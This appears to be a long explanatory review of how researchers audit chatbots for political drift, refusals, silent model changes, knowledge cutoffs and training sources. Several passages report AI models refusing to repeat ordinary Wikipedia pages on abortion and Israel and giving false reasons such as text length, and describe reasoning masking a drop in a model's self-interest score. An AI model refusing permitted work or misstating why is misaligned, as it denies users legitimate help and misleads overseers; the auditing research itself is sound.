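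The distances jumped on 3 September, 24 September and 2 October, and stayed at their new levels. The October jump happened because OpenAI switched the name "gpt-4o" from its May version of the model to its August version. The other two jumps have no known cause. The changes in wording were mild. Before 3 September, Claude 3.5 Sonnet typically answered a question about vote shares with "It's not possible to accurately predict". Afterwards it apologized first, then said much the same thing. On 23 September it described a forecast for Kamala Harris as "a net unfavorable rating", and a day later as "the challenges she faces in public perception".

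The 3 September jump appeared in several Claude and GPT models at once. Rival companies are unlikely to update their models on the same day, and the team was using a date-stamped version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet that should not have changed. The team switched to a different Perplexity model that day and may also have changed something else in its own software, such as the instructions it sent with each question, though Cen and colleagues leave the cause open. They do suspect their own set-up in the mid-October jump in GPT-4o with search, when more of its answers were hitting the study's length limit and breaking off.

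Answers also varied from day to day when nothing seemed to have changed. The team set the models that lacked search to temperature zero, at which a model should always choose its most likely next word. Yet when asked for recent stories that might hurt Biden, Gemini 1.0 Pro wrote about his son's business dealings on one day and about classified documents on another. Someone comparing one July answer with one October answer could easily have mistaken this variation for drift.

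### Small shifts to the right

In *Changing Tunes*, Nogueira and colleagues (2026) asked models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI 200 questions on 12 political topics every week for 36 weeks. They based the questions on real changes in regulation. The answers stayed mostly neutral but moved slightly to the right and became more hedged. The shifts were larger for some topics and models, and often coincided with the release of a new version.

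This timing suggests that the providers' own changes caused much of the drift. But a new version usually has a later cutoff, different filtering and different post-training, so we can't tell from the timing which of these mattered. The world also changed during the 36 weeks, so newer models had more evidence to draw on.

In *Evaluating Biases in Large Language Models Over Time*, Aksoy, Weber and colleagues (2026) collected 4,000 answers from GPT-3.5, GPT-4, GPT-4o and GPT-5.2. They used dated version names so that OpenAI could not update the models partway through. The newer models leaned less to the left. Liu, Panwang and Gu had reported a similar shift in *“Turning right”?*, based on more than 3,000 runs of the political compass test on versions of ChatGPT. The later versions scored further right but were still in the libertarian-left quarter of the chart.

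Both studies compare successive products, so they are good evidence of what a long-term ChatGPT user would have experienced. Because those products differ in almost every way, the studies provide little evidence about the effect of any particular data choice.

Brookings' *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable* reports less movement. Its researchers gave political quizzes to seven chatbots and found that only Grok's results had changed significantly as politics in Washington changed. The two findings are compatible if the shifts are small, because a short quiz can easily miss them. Levy Yeyati, Ciappa and Onofri (2026), in *Same Model, Different Politics?*, gave the political compass test to three generations of models in English and Spanish. Switching languages changed a model's measured ideology, sometimes by a substantial share of the gap between models. An audit in English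 may therefore misjudge the size of the drift that Spanish speakers see.

### Refusals about Israel and abortion

A chatbot can also change in what it declines to answer. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (Dai, Lurie and colleagues, 2025) describes AI Watchman, which asks models to repeat the text of 3,121 Wikipedia pages on 421 topics and records the refusals. In September 2025, GPT-5 refused 1.2% of the pages and GPT-4.1 refused 3.9%.

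Between 18 August and 1 September 2025, GPT-4.1's refusal rate for pages on Israel's global image rose from 20% to 60%. In early September, GPT-5's refusal rate for abortion rose from 0% to 20%, the same week the Texas legislature passed a bill against abortion medication. OpenAI had not announced a policy change on either subject.

The changes are smaller than these percentages suggest, because the team collected only about ten pages for each topic. The rise for abortion came from two pages, "History of abortion" and "Medical abortion", and the rise for Israel probably came from about four. The reasons models give for refusing are also unreliable. About 70% of GPT-4.1's refusals cited the length of the text, including one for a page on the persecution of Uyghurs, but the model repeated longer pages hundreds of times.

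Dai and colleagues checked the abortion result by running some pages through GPT-4.1 another 100 times each. The model refused "History of abortion" every time and never refused "Skilled worker", an unrelated control. It refused "Anti-abortion movements" 75 times, although it had repeated that page in the regular tests, so a single test of such a page has a one-in-four chance of finding no refusal. They conclude that refusals about abortion probably did increase. This would be more certain if they had also run each page 100 times in July.

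The causes remain guesswork. Metaxa, who worked on the system, accepts in her article with Engler that the data "cannot prove a definitive causal link" to events in Gaza or Texas. They add that GPT-5's refusals about abortion returned to normal after a week. Such a brief change probably came from a safety filter or a small adjustment to the model. It almost certainly did not come from the pretraining corpus, since no developer would retrain a large model twice in a fortnight.

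### Thirty days of judgments from five chatbots

Most of these audits reached the models through programming interfaces. *Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms* (Vasilyev, 2026) used the consumer chat windows instead. From 13 September to 12 October 2026, it tested five configurations: Mistral's chatbot in Think mode, Gemini Flash 3.6, Claude Sonnet 5, and Claude Opus 5 at two levels of effort.

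Each of the five configurations scored 55 items twice a day for 30 days, in a fresh chat each time, which produced 16,500 judgments. Forty of the items were actions by the last four US administrations, scored from −5 to +5 for their long-term effect on the country. The other 15 were hypothetical reforms, scored from 1 to 5. Each score came with a confidence rating and a short comment.

Vasilyev defined the drift of an item over d days as the average difference between scores given d days apart:

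drift(d) = (1 / 4|T_d|) Σ |v(t + d, i) − v(t, j)|

Here v(t, j) is the score from run j on day t, and T_d is the set of 30 − d days that have a counterpart d days later. The sum covers those days and all four pairings of a run from the earlier day with a run from the later one. Suppose a chatbot scores an action 3 and 4 on Monday, then 1 and 2 on Tuesday. The four differences are 2, 3, 1 and 2, so the average is 2. The two scores from the same day differ by only 1. The average includes random variation as well as real movement, so that same-day difference is the baseline.

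For the presidential actions, scores from two runs on the same day differed by 0.27 to 0.55 points. Scores from consecutive days differed by a further 0.08 to 0.20 points. Vasilyev attributes this increase mainly to the order of the items, which changed every day but was the same for both runs on a given day. Over the next 24 days, the difference grew by only another 0.06 to 0.14 points for every chatbot except Mistral's. Waiting 25 days usually changed a score less than switching to another company's chatbot did.

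All five chatbots gave the Obama and Biden administrations positive average scores and both Trump administrations negative ones. The scores could be wrong despite this agreement, because models trained on similar text can share errors, and Claude Opus 5 had helped to choose the actions.

### Sonnet 5 and the August cutoff

Vasilyev also asked the Claude models every day for their knowledge cutoff. Sonnet 5 usually answered January 2026. On six days, 18 to 21 September and 23 and 24 September, it answered the end of August 2026. On 28 September it gave both answers. Its judgments were different on the six August days:

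| Sonnet 5's answers | August days | January days | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length of comments, in characters | 82.5 | 71.0 | below 0.0001 |
| Effect of the reforms (1 to 5) | 3.41 | 3.67 | 0.0004 |
| How contested the reforms are (1 to 5) | 3.49 | 3.78 | below 0.0001 |
| Presidential actions scored 0 | 4.6% | 2.1% | 0.02 |

The p-values come from a permutation test, which measures how often chance alone would produce a gap this large. If the August label meant nothing, any six of the 29 days with a clear answer could have carried it. There are 29! / (6! × 23!) = 475,020 ways to choose six days. The test calculates the gap for each choice, and p is the share of choices with a gap at least as large as the real one. For comment length, fewer than 48 of the 475,020 choices had a gap that large.

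The test treats days as interchangeable, which is a generous assumption because the August days fell close together, and anything else that lasted a week could have caused the gap. The best evidence against another cause comes from 22 September, the only day when Sonnet 5 went back to reporting January. The length of its comments and its ratings of how contested the reforms were both returned to normal that day, then changed again the next.

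The name "Sonnet 5" probably led to two different models, or two configurations of one model, on different days. Anthropic can't have added seven months of training data to the model's weights on one day, removed them on the next and put them back on the third. The change in answers therefore doesn't show that the extra data made Sonnet 5 more sceptical about reform, because the second model or configuration could have differed in its post-training, its instructions or both.

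Newer data also doesn't explain the pattern of changes well. Seven more months of news would contain a lot about the consequences of recent presidential actions and very little about reforms that nobody had carried out. Yet the reform ratings changed, while the size of the action scores and the confidence in them did not change significantly. The longer comments are a matter of style, which depends mostly on post-training and instructions.

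The reported cutoff date is therefore useful mainly as a sign of which system was answering. It might not be that system's real cutoff, and finding the real one requires testing the system on dated facts. A model with no new knowledge could report the same date if the date in its system prompt were changed.

### Mistral's new interface and a cautious week for Opus 5

On 27 September, Mistral moved Vasilyev's account to a new version of its chat service. The visible differences were a renamed option and, a day later, a missing button, but the answers changed far more. Comments on the actions grew from an average of 31 characters to 90, confidence in them fell from 4.05 to 2.92 out of 5, and the average size of a score fell from 3.20 to 2.50. The new answers were also closer to those of the other chatbots.

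Mistral had documented that the old Think mode ran on its Magistral models but did not state which model the new one used. The change may have involved new training data, but the study cannot separate its effect from that of everything else Mistral replaced. Mistral was also moving accounts in phases, so two people asking the same question on the same day could have been using different systems.

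This step accounts for most of the unusual drift in Mistral's scores, which rose from 0.67 points after one day to about 1.0 after 25 days. The daily scores fall into two fairly steady periods with a break between them, but the average curve makes the change look gradual.

The third episode has no known cause. On five of the seven days from 15 to 21 September, Claude Opus 5 gave more neutral judgments at both effort levels. Its scores moved towards zero for all four administrations, and words of doubt such as "contested" became about twice as common. At the higher effort level, the share of actions it scored exactly zero rose from 2.5% to 14.3%. Its reported cutoff stayed the same throughout, and Anthropic's published prompts did not change in that period.

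The unusual spell ended on 22 September, when Anthropic released Opus 5.5. Vasilyev had found its five days by looking at the data, and testing days chosen that way would exaggerate the evidence. Vasilyev therefore reported a fairer test, comparing all nine days before the release with all 21 from the release onwards. Eleven of the 12 measures still differed significantly. However, the release date may have seemed the natural place to split the data only because the spell was already known to end there.

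Sonnet 5's oddities also fall on release dates. It went back to the January cutoff for a day on 22 September, and it gave both cutoffs on 28 September, when Sonnet 5.5 appeared. Anthropic may have been changing which models it served as it prepared these releases, but this is speculation.

A weekly audit of Opus 5 might have fallen on one of the five unusual days and recorded a move to the political centre, or it might have missed the episode.

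### Post-training as a rival explanation

Post-training is probably the strongest alternative to pretraining data as an explanation for drift between releases. *Value Drifts* (Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) tracked the political stances of base models from the Llama 3 and Qwen 3 families through post-training. The models answered 550 questions on 11 topics (for example, "Should we close the gates and stop immigration?"), and GPT-4o judged whether each answer supported, opposed or was neutral on the topic.

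The first step, training on example answers, had a large and fast effect. The team trained the same small Llama model on two popular sets of examples:

- With WildChat, which consists of real conversations with GPT-3.5, the probability of a neutral answer on immigration rose by 0.38. Most of the change came in the first tenth of training.
- With Alpaca, a set of machine-written tasks, neutral answers barely increased and the probability of an answer in favour of immigration rose by 0.15.

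The examples themselves differed in the same way. About 72% of the relevant WildChat answers were neutral, while 67% of the Alpaca ones were supportive. Both sets were built to teach models to follow instructions, with no political purpose. Post-training data can therefore also shift political answers. A company could produce the extra hedging that *Changing Tunes* reports by switching to a more cautious set of examples, even if it kept the same corpus and cutoff.

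The second step, in which the model learns to prefer one of two answers, usually had less effect. Bhatia and colleagues call its effect minimal with standard datasets, in which the two answers tend to differ more in tone than in opinion. That slightly understates it, since one method raised the probability of support on climate change by 0.27. When they wrote 9,453 pairs of answers that took opposite sides, some methods changed the model's positions a lot and others hardly at all.

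These experiments did not vary pretraining, so they can't show whether it matters more than post-training. They do show that post-training alone can produce the kind of shifts that audits find. Bladon and Bent's comparison of seven models before and after post-training also suggests this.

### Prompts, routing, search and chance

A change to the system prompt can alter answers within minutes. This could plausibly explain drift in a chat app, but it can't explain drift in the models that Cen and colleagues tested without search, because the researchers supplied their own instructions.

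A provider can also send requests to a different model under the same name, as Anthropic seems to have done with Sonnet 5. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) reports hourly checks for such changes on 189 services that let programmers use a model. The checks compare the probabilities that each model gives to its next word, which are far more sensitive to changes in the model than the words themselves. In just over four months, they found 37 suspected changes at seven providers, 34 of them in openly published models, which users might have expected to stay the same. Two of the providers, Lambda and Nebius AI, said that they couldn't share details.

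*API-TAIL* (2026) presents a method that needs only a few hundred requests to detect a provider that substitutes another model 10% of the time. It allows for harmless variation from running the same model on different equipment. But a test like this only detects a change and doesn't identify it. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) lists possible causes of a positive result, including further training, compression, copying into a smaller model and a new system prompt. Chat apps also don't usually show word probabilities, so Vasilyev had to rely on the answers.

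Search also makes answers vary. In the 2024 election study, the version of Gemini without search kept referring to an unnamed "Democratic candidate" when asked whom voters trusted on the economy. The version with search named Harris, but within a few days in September its answers ranged from a clear lead for Harris to an even split. Changes in the polls, the search results or which pages the model used could have caused this.

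The last alternative explanation for a changed answer is chance, which auditors can measure by immediately asking the same question again. Vasilyev cites an audit of three chatbots on Russian disinformation about Ukraine, in which repeating a prompt in a new chat produced answers of different accuracy for up to 53% of the prompts.

### The smallest change a test can detect

An audit that finds no drift may just have been too small to detect it. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) gives a way to calculate the smallest drift an audit can detect. The paper studies safety traits such as self-interest, not politics, in two small open models, but the statistics apply to any repeated set of questions.

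The procedure starts with a null test, in which an unchanged model answers every question twice, so any difference between the two rounds is noise. In 40 null tests on self-interest, the rounds typically differed by about three percentage points. The statistical check wrongly signalled a change in two of the 40, which matches its intended error rate.

The next step is to work out the smallest change that the test would detect 80% of the time, with a 5% risk of a false alarm:

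smallest detectable change = (1.96 + 0.84) × standard error = 2.8 × s / √n

The 1.96 comes from the limit on false alarms and the 0.84 from the 80% target. Here s is the spread of the changes from question to question, and n is the number of independent questions. Rewordings of one question don't count separately, because their answers tend to move together.

Suppose an auditor scores stances from −1 to 1 and s is 0.4, which is an invented figure. For a comparison of two dates:

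| Independent questions | Smallest detectable change in stance |
|---|---|
| 17 | 0.27 |
| 50 | 0.16 |
| 200 | 0.08 |
| 800 | 0.04 |

Halving the limit takes four times as many questions. The first row matters because an audit of 200 questions on 12 topics has only about 17 per topic. It could detect quite a small overall shift, but on a single topic such as immigration it would detect only a large one. Repeating the audit weekly averages out some of the chance variation but doesn't make the 17 questions more representative of their topic.

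An overall score can hide a change in one component, or changes that cancel each other out. In a preliminary run, Kaplan found no detectable change across seven traits combined, although the score for self-interest had dropped by about 18 points. A chatbot could likewise move right on crime and left on health care while its average stayed the same.

Two of the other findings would affect political audits if they also held for political answers. Readings of the same model on different servers differed by up to three points, so a small shift might reflect only the equipment. Reasoning before answering could also hide a change almost completely. After training in which three-quarters of the examples were harmful medical advice, one model's score for self-interest fell by 30 points with reasoning switched off and by about one point with it on. Nobody seems to have checked whether reasoning hides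 political drift in the same way. Extra effort did not hide Vasilyev's Opus 5 episode, which appeared at both effort levels.

The scoring method also has to stay fixed. Many auditors use a language model to classify the answers, and its biases largely cancel out if it classifies answers from both dates in the same way. If the provider updates that model between the two dates, auditors may mistake a change in the scoring for drift in the answers.

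### Isolating the effect of data

Outsiders can test several of the rival causes with simple comparisons:

| Possible cause | Comparison |
|---|---|
| Chance | The same version, asked repeatedly within an hour |
| Search | The same version on the same day, with search on and off |
| System prompt | The same version with and without the provider's prompt, where it is public |
| A substituted model | Word probabilities now and earlier, where the provider shows them |
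| Pretraining data or post-training | None with a commercial model, because releases usually change both |

Testing the last row requires someone who can train models. An experimenter would start with two copies of a corpus that differ in one respect, such as whether they include two particular newspapers. The copy without those newspapers should get the same amount of other news from the same dates, so that both models have the same amount to learn from. The experimenter would train a model on each copy, give both the same post-training, and save them as fixed versions. Both would then answer the same questions on the same equipment, with the same instructions and search off.

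Kaplan's results show why the control has to be this close. One model's refusal rate for harmful requests fell by 19 percentage points after training on *correct* medical advice. Someone who compared a model trained on bad advice with the untouched original would have blamed the bad advice for an effect that further training alone had caused. An auditor who compares this year's chatbot with last year's makes the same kind of comparison.

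The experimenter should also train each model at least twice from different random starting points, because two training runs on identical data can produce slightly different models. If the models trained with the newspapers differ from those trained without them by more than the repeat runs differ from each other, the newspapers are the likely cause. Testing all the models both before and after post-training would show whether that stage hid or enlarged the effect. Questions about subjects the newspapers never covered would be a further check, since those answers shouldn't change.

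Waight and colleagues came fairly close to this with Llama 2, although they added their text at the end of pretraining. For a commercial chatbot, only the developer could run the full experiment, and even a small version would require paying for several extra training runs. A cheaper option is to keep old versions available under fixed names. Auditors could then at least ask last year's model and this year's the same question on the same afternoon, which would rule out changes in the news, the servers and their own software as causes of any difference in the answers.

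## Working out a model's real cutoff from its answers

Asking a model when its knowledge ends is the easiest method, but the answer is often wrong. For *LLMLagBench* (2025), Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues asked 35 models for their cutoffs. The open model gpt-oss-120b answered September 2021, although OpenAI, its developer, puts the cutoff in mid-2024. September 2021 was the stated cutoff of the much older GPT-3.5, so the answer may come from text written by or about that model.

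A model has no record of its own training to consult. In *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (2026), van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues asked two small Olmo 2 models for the current year in ten ways. After pretraining, the answers varied and averaged between 2011 and 2016. After the first step of post-training, all ten answers were 2023, the most common year in the example answers used at that step. A developer that reuses old examples could therefore teach a new model an old date. Some models are also given a date in their prompt. *The Date You Didn't Set* (Zahran, Fouda and Khasawneh, 2026) shows that the standard prompt for Meta's Llama 3.2 includes a line giving its cutoff, which the model can repeat. Vasilyev found that Claude Sonnet 5 gave different cutoffs on different days.

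Asking a model whether it knows a particular fact isn't much better. *LLMs Don't Know What They Know* (Qian, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested models with multiple-choice questions on US economic figures, share prices and interest-rate decisions. GPT-5 chose the right answer for 76% of the facts that were hard to guess, but answered that it knew only 38% of a larger set that included them. When it answered that it didn't know, its choice was still right 61% of the time, against about 27% for guessing. Llama 3.3, by contrast, did no better than guessing on facts from after mid-2021, but kept answering that it knew them for facts up to early 2023.

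### Dated copies of the same article

A better method is to test which version of a document a model finds most predictable. The standard measure is *perplexity*, which is low when a model gives high probabilities to the words that actually come next:

perplexity = exp[−(1/N) Σ ln P(tokenᵢ | earlier tokens)]

Here N is the number of tokens in the text. If a model gives three successive tokens probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, the perplexity is 4, which means the model was as uncertain on average as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens. Perplexity is closely related to the "surprise" score that the talkie team used.

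Cheng, Marone and colleagues (2024), in *Dated Data*, used perplexity to find the effective cutoffs of open models for Wikipedia:

1. They took about 5,000 of the most frequently edited articles and collected the version of each one that was live in every month from April 2016 to April 2023.
2. They calculated a model's perplexity on the first 512 tokens of each version.
3. For each month, they dropped the highest and lowest 2.5% of the results and averaged the rest.
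4. They rescaled the monthly averages to run from 0 to 1 and took the lowest month as the effective cutoff.

A dip in one month suggests that the model's training text most resembled that month's versions of the articles. Easier subjects are an unlikely explanation, because every month contains the same articles.

The method worked well on models trained on the Pile, a corpus with a Wikipedia copy from March 2020. Their perplexity was lowest for that month. But RedPajama, whose training data included a Wikipedia copy from March 2023, had its lowest perplexity for mid-2019. Cheng and colleagues searched its training data and found that more than 80% of the Wikipedia text came from versions older than 2023.

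Most of those older versions came from web crawls. Other sites copy Wikipedia articles and leave the copies online for years, so a crawl from 2023 can pick up an article as it stood in 2016. Deduplication often misses copies that differ only in spacing or citation numbers, and it can't identify which version is current. Even a model trained only on RefinedWeb, which excludes Wikipedia itself, had a clear low point for Wikipedia around January 2020, because the dataset included copies from other sites.

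Deduplication can also move a model's effective cutoff in the wrong direction. The Pile's creators deliberately included their March 2020 copy of Wikipedia three times. When researchers deduplicated the Pile, they removed the repeats, and the models trained on it had an earlier effective cutoff.

A model with a 2023 cutoff may most closely reflect the 2019 version of a politician's biography. It may still contain information about a 2022 election, since some of its training text is newer. But when the versions conflict, for example over which party the politician belongs to, the model may repeat the older one because its training text includes more copies of it.

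Van Adrichem and colleagues compared the method's estimates with the training cutoffs of 13 open models and found an average error of 2.71 years. Much of that gap reflects what Cheng and colleagues set out to show, that the low point gives the date of the most familiar Wikipedia text rather than the date of the last document. To estimate the end of the training data, van Adrichem and colleagues used verb tense. They gave each model phrases such as "In 1960 there" and "In 2040 there", and looked for the first year in which words like "is" and "will" were more likely than "was" and "were". This approach had an average error of only 0.85 years, but it can't show whether knowledge of one subject ends earlier than the rest.

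Both methods need the probabilities a model assigns to possible next tokens. Many commercial services withhold these, so outsiders have to work from the answers alone.

### Questions about dated events

Pęzik and colleagues built *LLMLagBench* for models that can be examined only through their answers. They sampled about 80,000 news items from 2021 to 2025, grouped them by story, and had a DeepSeek model draft about 8,400 questions. They then checked every question by hand and kept 1,713 whose answers nobody could reliably have predicted. They kept a question about who was shot dead outside a New York hotel on 4 December 2024, for example, but rejected questions like one about the date of Cinco de Mayo in 2021.

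That leaves about seven questions a week. About half came from two British outlets, The Independent and the Daily Mail, and the rest from other British and American ones, so good knowledge of Polish politics, for example, might not raise a model's score.

The DeepSeek model scored each answer from 0 to 2 for agreement with the correct one, and its scores agreed closely with those of two human annotators on 500 questions. The team then put the scores in date order and used an algorithm to find the points at which the average changed. In its simplest form, such an algorithm looks for the breaks that minimise:

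cost = Σ (score − average score of its segment)² + penalty × number of breaks

The algorithm adds a break only if it improves the fit by enough to outweigh the penalty. Without the penalty, it could put a break after every question. The number of breaks isn't fixed in advance, so a model can have several.

| Model | Stated cutoff | Cutoff the model gave | Measured drops |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | October 2023 | October 2023 | October 2023 |
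| Grok 4 | November 2024 | Late 2023 | November 2024, January 2025 |
| Gemma 3 27B | August 2024 | November 2023 | February 2023, May 2024 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | January 2025 | April 2024 | February 2023, December 2024 |
| gpt-oss-120b | Mid-2024 | September 2021 | September 2023 |

The last measured drop is usually fairly close to the stated cutoff. The largest gap in the table is for gpt-oss-120b, whose score fell from 0.72 to 0.19 most of a year before its stated cutoff. It scored poorly even on earlier events, so it may have been trained on text from 2024 but retained little of it.

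Scores dropped more than once for 22 of the 35 models. Claude Sonnet 4's average score was 1.25 until February 2023, 0.93 from then until December 2024, and 0.05 after that. Pęzik and colleagues suggest that Anthropic may have trained it on data up to early 2023 and then added a more limited selection of later text.

However, their full results show a drop in February 2023 for thirteen models from nine companies, which are unlikely to have all ended a training stage in the same month. The companies may all have used web archives that contain less news from after that date, or the questions may have become harder. Grok 3 and GPT-4o had no drop then, so the questions can't have become much harder for every model, but weaker models might have struggled with them. The February drop is therefore poor evidence about how Anthropic trained Claude.

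### How far the measured dates agree

In *FinCutBench*, Li, Wan and colleagues (2026) tested more recent models with 200 four-option questions for each month, in Chinese and English, on economics, public policy and markets. They looked for the first month in which accuracy had finished falling. For Claude Haiku 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash, that month matched the stated cutoff. For GPT-6 Astra it was June 2026, although OpenAI gives the cutoff as 30 April, so the model's training seems to have included some information about May. Paleka, Goel and colleagues point out in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) that a stated cutoff does not guarantee that a model's training included nothing later. The release date is the firmest upper limit on a model's real cutoff.

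Other tests have found that a model's knowledge can end before its published cutoff. *HindsightBench* (Jia, 2026) repeatedly gave models a past month and checked how often they recalled the economic outcome that followed. For five of the seven models with a published cutoff, recall collapsed between three and eight months before that date.

Different tests can also give different cutoffs for the same model. Jia's test put Claude Haiku 4.5's cutoff at October 2024, while Li and colleagues' test put it at February 2025. Qian and colleagues dated the end of Llama 3.3's knowledge to mid-2021, and Pęzik and colleagues dated it to September 2023. A share price must appear many times in the training data before a model can reproduce it exactly, but a single report of a famous person's death may be enough. A measured cutoff is therefore valid only for the kind of fact tested.

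Chance adds to the disagreement. Li and colleagues redrew their sample of questions 1,000 times and recalculated the date each time. For Haiku 4.5, fewer than half of the redraws gave February 2025, and the middle 90% of the dates ran from July 2024 to April 2025. Jia's October date falls inside that range, so the two tests may not conflict.

The stated date can be ambiguous too. Anthropic publishes two dates for each model, a "reliable knowledge cutoff" and a "training data cutoff". *Claude Fable 5* lists January 2026 for both, but for Haiku 4.5 they are February and July 2025. A test of Haiku 4.5 that finds a drop in February would match the reliable knowledge cutoff but be five months earlier than the training data cutoff. Some developers publish no date, so researchers have to rely on a measured one, as *Re-Search* (2026) does for Alibaba's Qwen3.6.

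The method can fail completely on small models. Qian and colleagues tried it on the ChronoGPT and DatedGPT models, whose cutoffs are known exactly. The models scored between 25% and 30% both before and after those dates, so the test couldn't detect the cutoffs.

### A worked example on one political topic

Suppose an auditor wants to know whether a model's knowledge of one country's asylum policy ends earlier than its knowledge of general news. For each month of 2025, the auditor writes 200 four-option questions on general news and 20 on asylum policy. The model can't search and must pick an option, so guessing would get about 25% right. The scores in this example are invented.

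| Month in 2025 | General news | Asylum policy |
|---|---|---|
| January | 71% | 70% |
| February | 69% | 65% |
| March | 70% | 75% |
| April | 72% | 35% |
| May | 68% | 30% |
| June | 70% | 40% |
| July | 71% | 30% |
| August | 31% | 25% |
| September | 27% | 30% |

Both columns average 70% over the first three months. A simple rule, similar to the one that Qian and colleagues used, puts the cutoff at the last month in which the score is above the midpoint between this early level and guessing:

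25% + (70% − 25%) / 2 = 47.5%

The general cutoff is July and the asylum cutoff is March. If the government changed the asylum rules in May, the model would probably describe the old ones, even though it could answer most questions about other news from May.

The gap is too large to be explained by an unlucky choice of questions. From April to July the model got 27 of the 80 asylum questions right. At its earlier rate of 70% it would have got about 56, with a standard error of √(80 × 0.7 × 0.3) ≈ 4.1, so the result is about seven standard errors too low. With only five questions a month, a model that answers 70% of questions correctly would by chance get two or fewer right about 16% of the time, and would probably have at least one such month in a year.

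The later asylum questions might also just be harder. The auditor can check this with a newer model. If that model scores about 70% on asylum policy both from April to July and from before April, difficulty is probably not the cause.

The most innocent remaining explanation is that the press lost interest in asylum after March, leaving fewer reports to learn from. If so, other subjects with equally little coverage should show a similar drop. If they don't, filtering becomes more plausible. A newspaper that covered asylum closely might have blocked the developer's crawler in April, or a new quality filter might have removed the campaign groups' websites. Testing the model on facts that only one source reported can help identify which source is missing, because the model's errors should be concentrated on that source's facts.

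Post-training could also be responsible, since a developer may have trained the model to avoid asylum questions, or to decline them when they concern recent events. The auditor can check this by asking the same questions in open form. If the model refuses the open questions but picks the right options in the multiple-choice version, it has the information and its training is preventing it from answering. In this example the multiple-choice scores fell too, so missing knowledge is the better explanation.

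No published test seems to have measured the cutoff for a single political topic in this way. The closest is Li and colleagues' breakdown by subject. For Claude Haiku 5.5, accuracy finished falling in March 2026 on market movements, in June on industries and in August on economics and public policy. Each date rests on only 50 questions a month, so it is less certain than the overall cutoff. Still, the results suggest that a model's cutoff can differ by several months between subjects.

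### What can spoil the tests

Search is the most obvious problem, because a model that can look up last week's news has no visible cutoff. Jia warns that several recent services switch search on by default. Auditors therefore have to turn it off and confirm this, which is easier through a programming interface than in a chat app.

Facts in the system prompt have a similar effect on a smaller scale. The prompts for Claude Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 gave the winner of the 2024 presidential election, so a question about the winner would have tested the prompt, not the training data. One such fact hardly matters among 200 questions on varied subjects, but it matters a lot if the auditor judges the cutoff by asking who is president.

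Even the date in the prompt can change the results. Many open models automatically receive today's date before each conversation. Zahran and colleagues tested six of them on mathematics, coding and similar tasks, changing only that date. Switching between two dates in the 2024–2026 range typically turned 6.6% of the answers from right to wrong or the reverse. Most of these changes cancelled out, so the overall score typically moved by only 2.3 percentage points. The changes might not cancel out among 20 asylum questions, so an auditor should keep the date fixed.

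Refusals are harder to deal with. Pęzik and colleagues told models to write "I don't know" when they didn't know an answer, and Claude Sonnet 4 refused 95% of the questions about events after December 2024. The model may know nothing about those events, but a model trained to decline questions about anything after a certain date would score just as low, even if its training data ran for another six months. The team counts refusals separately, which reveals this risk but doesn't remove it. Multiple choice with no "don't know" option avoids most refusals. In that format, GPT-5 correctly answered questions it had claimed not to know.

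A provider can also instruct a model to act as if its knowledge ended earlier. In *Can Prompts Rewind Time for LLMs?* (2025), Gao, Zhang and colleagues tried this with DeepSeek-V3, Llama 3.1 405B and GPT-4o. They used three kinds of question:

- For facts that had changed, such as who the US president was, the instruction worked about 82.5% of the time.
- For words that had gained a new meaning, such as "TikTok", it worked about 70% of the time.
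- For the consequences of a later event, it worked only about 19% of the time.

One of the questions about consequences set a pretend cutoff of 2018 and asked when the Tokyo Olympics would take place. The right answer is 2020, because nobody in 2018 knew that a pandemic would delay the Games until 2021. An answer of 2021 shows that the model has information about the pandemic, even though the question didn't ask about it.

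An auditor who suspects a pretended cutoff should therefore ask about the consequences of later events. If a model claims to know nothing after September 2024, asking who is likely to be running a particular US government department in 2026 may reveal more than asking who won the election. This won't always work, because models that reason before answering kept up the pretence far better on these questions. DeepSeek-R1 did so about 70% of the time, compared with about 14% for DeepSeek-V3. *Can LLMs Be Constrained to the Past?* (Asai, Lin and colleagues, 2026) also reports that models did better when they were made to restate the pretended cutoff and recall relevant facts from before it.

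Asking for a forecast is another way to detect later information in a model that has been told to answer as if on a past date. When Qian and colleagues gave GPT-5 this instruction, the share of answers in which it presented the outcome as known fell from 39% to 1%, but its accuracy barely changed, from 76% to 75%. The model could follow the instruction and still pick the true figure by presenting it as a prediction. On Gao and colleagues' factual questions, picking the up-to-date answer meant breaking the instruction.

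Where token probabilities are available, a model's verb tenses are harder to disguise than the year it states. Van Adrichem and colleagues told models in prompts that it was a different year, testing 351 years. The models stated the prompted year 94.6% of the time, but their verb tenses implied that year only 1.7% of the time.

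## Working out which sources a model was trained on

A model that can finish a newspaper's distinctive sentences word for word almost certainly trained on them, but a model that can't may still have trained on every article the newspaper published, because models memorise only a small part of their training text.

A correct completion is much stronger evidence that a newspaper is in the corpus than a failure is that it's missing. Suppose, for illustration, that a model completes 5% of the distinctive phrases from a newspaper in its corpus and, by lucky guesses, 0.1% of those from a newspaper outside it. A correct completion is then 5 / 0.1 = 50 times as likely if the newspaper is in the corpus, but a failure is only 99.9 / 95 = about 1.05 times as likely if it's missing.

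A hundred failures in a row are stronger evidence, because they would be (99.9 / 95)¹⁰⁰ ≈ 150 times as likely if the newspaper is missing from the corpus as if it is included. That figure assumes the model completes 5% of phrases from newspapers in its corpus. If it completes only 0.5%, the same hundred failures are just 1.5 times as likely. An auditor therefore needs to know how often the model completes phrases from a comparable newspaper that it did train on.

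### Completing phrases from Chinese state media

Waight and colleagues, who found state-coordinated articles in an open Chinese corpus, used a completion test to look for the same text in commercial models, whose corpora are secret:

1. They selected 1,000 twenty-word phrases that best distinguished state-coordinated articles from other Chinese web pages, and 1,000 that best marked the other pages.
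2. They gave each model the first ten words of a phrase and asked it to continue, with the temperature set to zero.
3. They left out any phrase that the model refused to complete.
4. They counted a phrase as memorised if the model's ending was a near copy of the real one.

A near copy had to have a normalised edit distance below 0.4, which is roughly the number of single-character changes needed to turn one text into the other, divided by the length. A 20-character ending could have seven wrong characters and still count.

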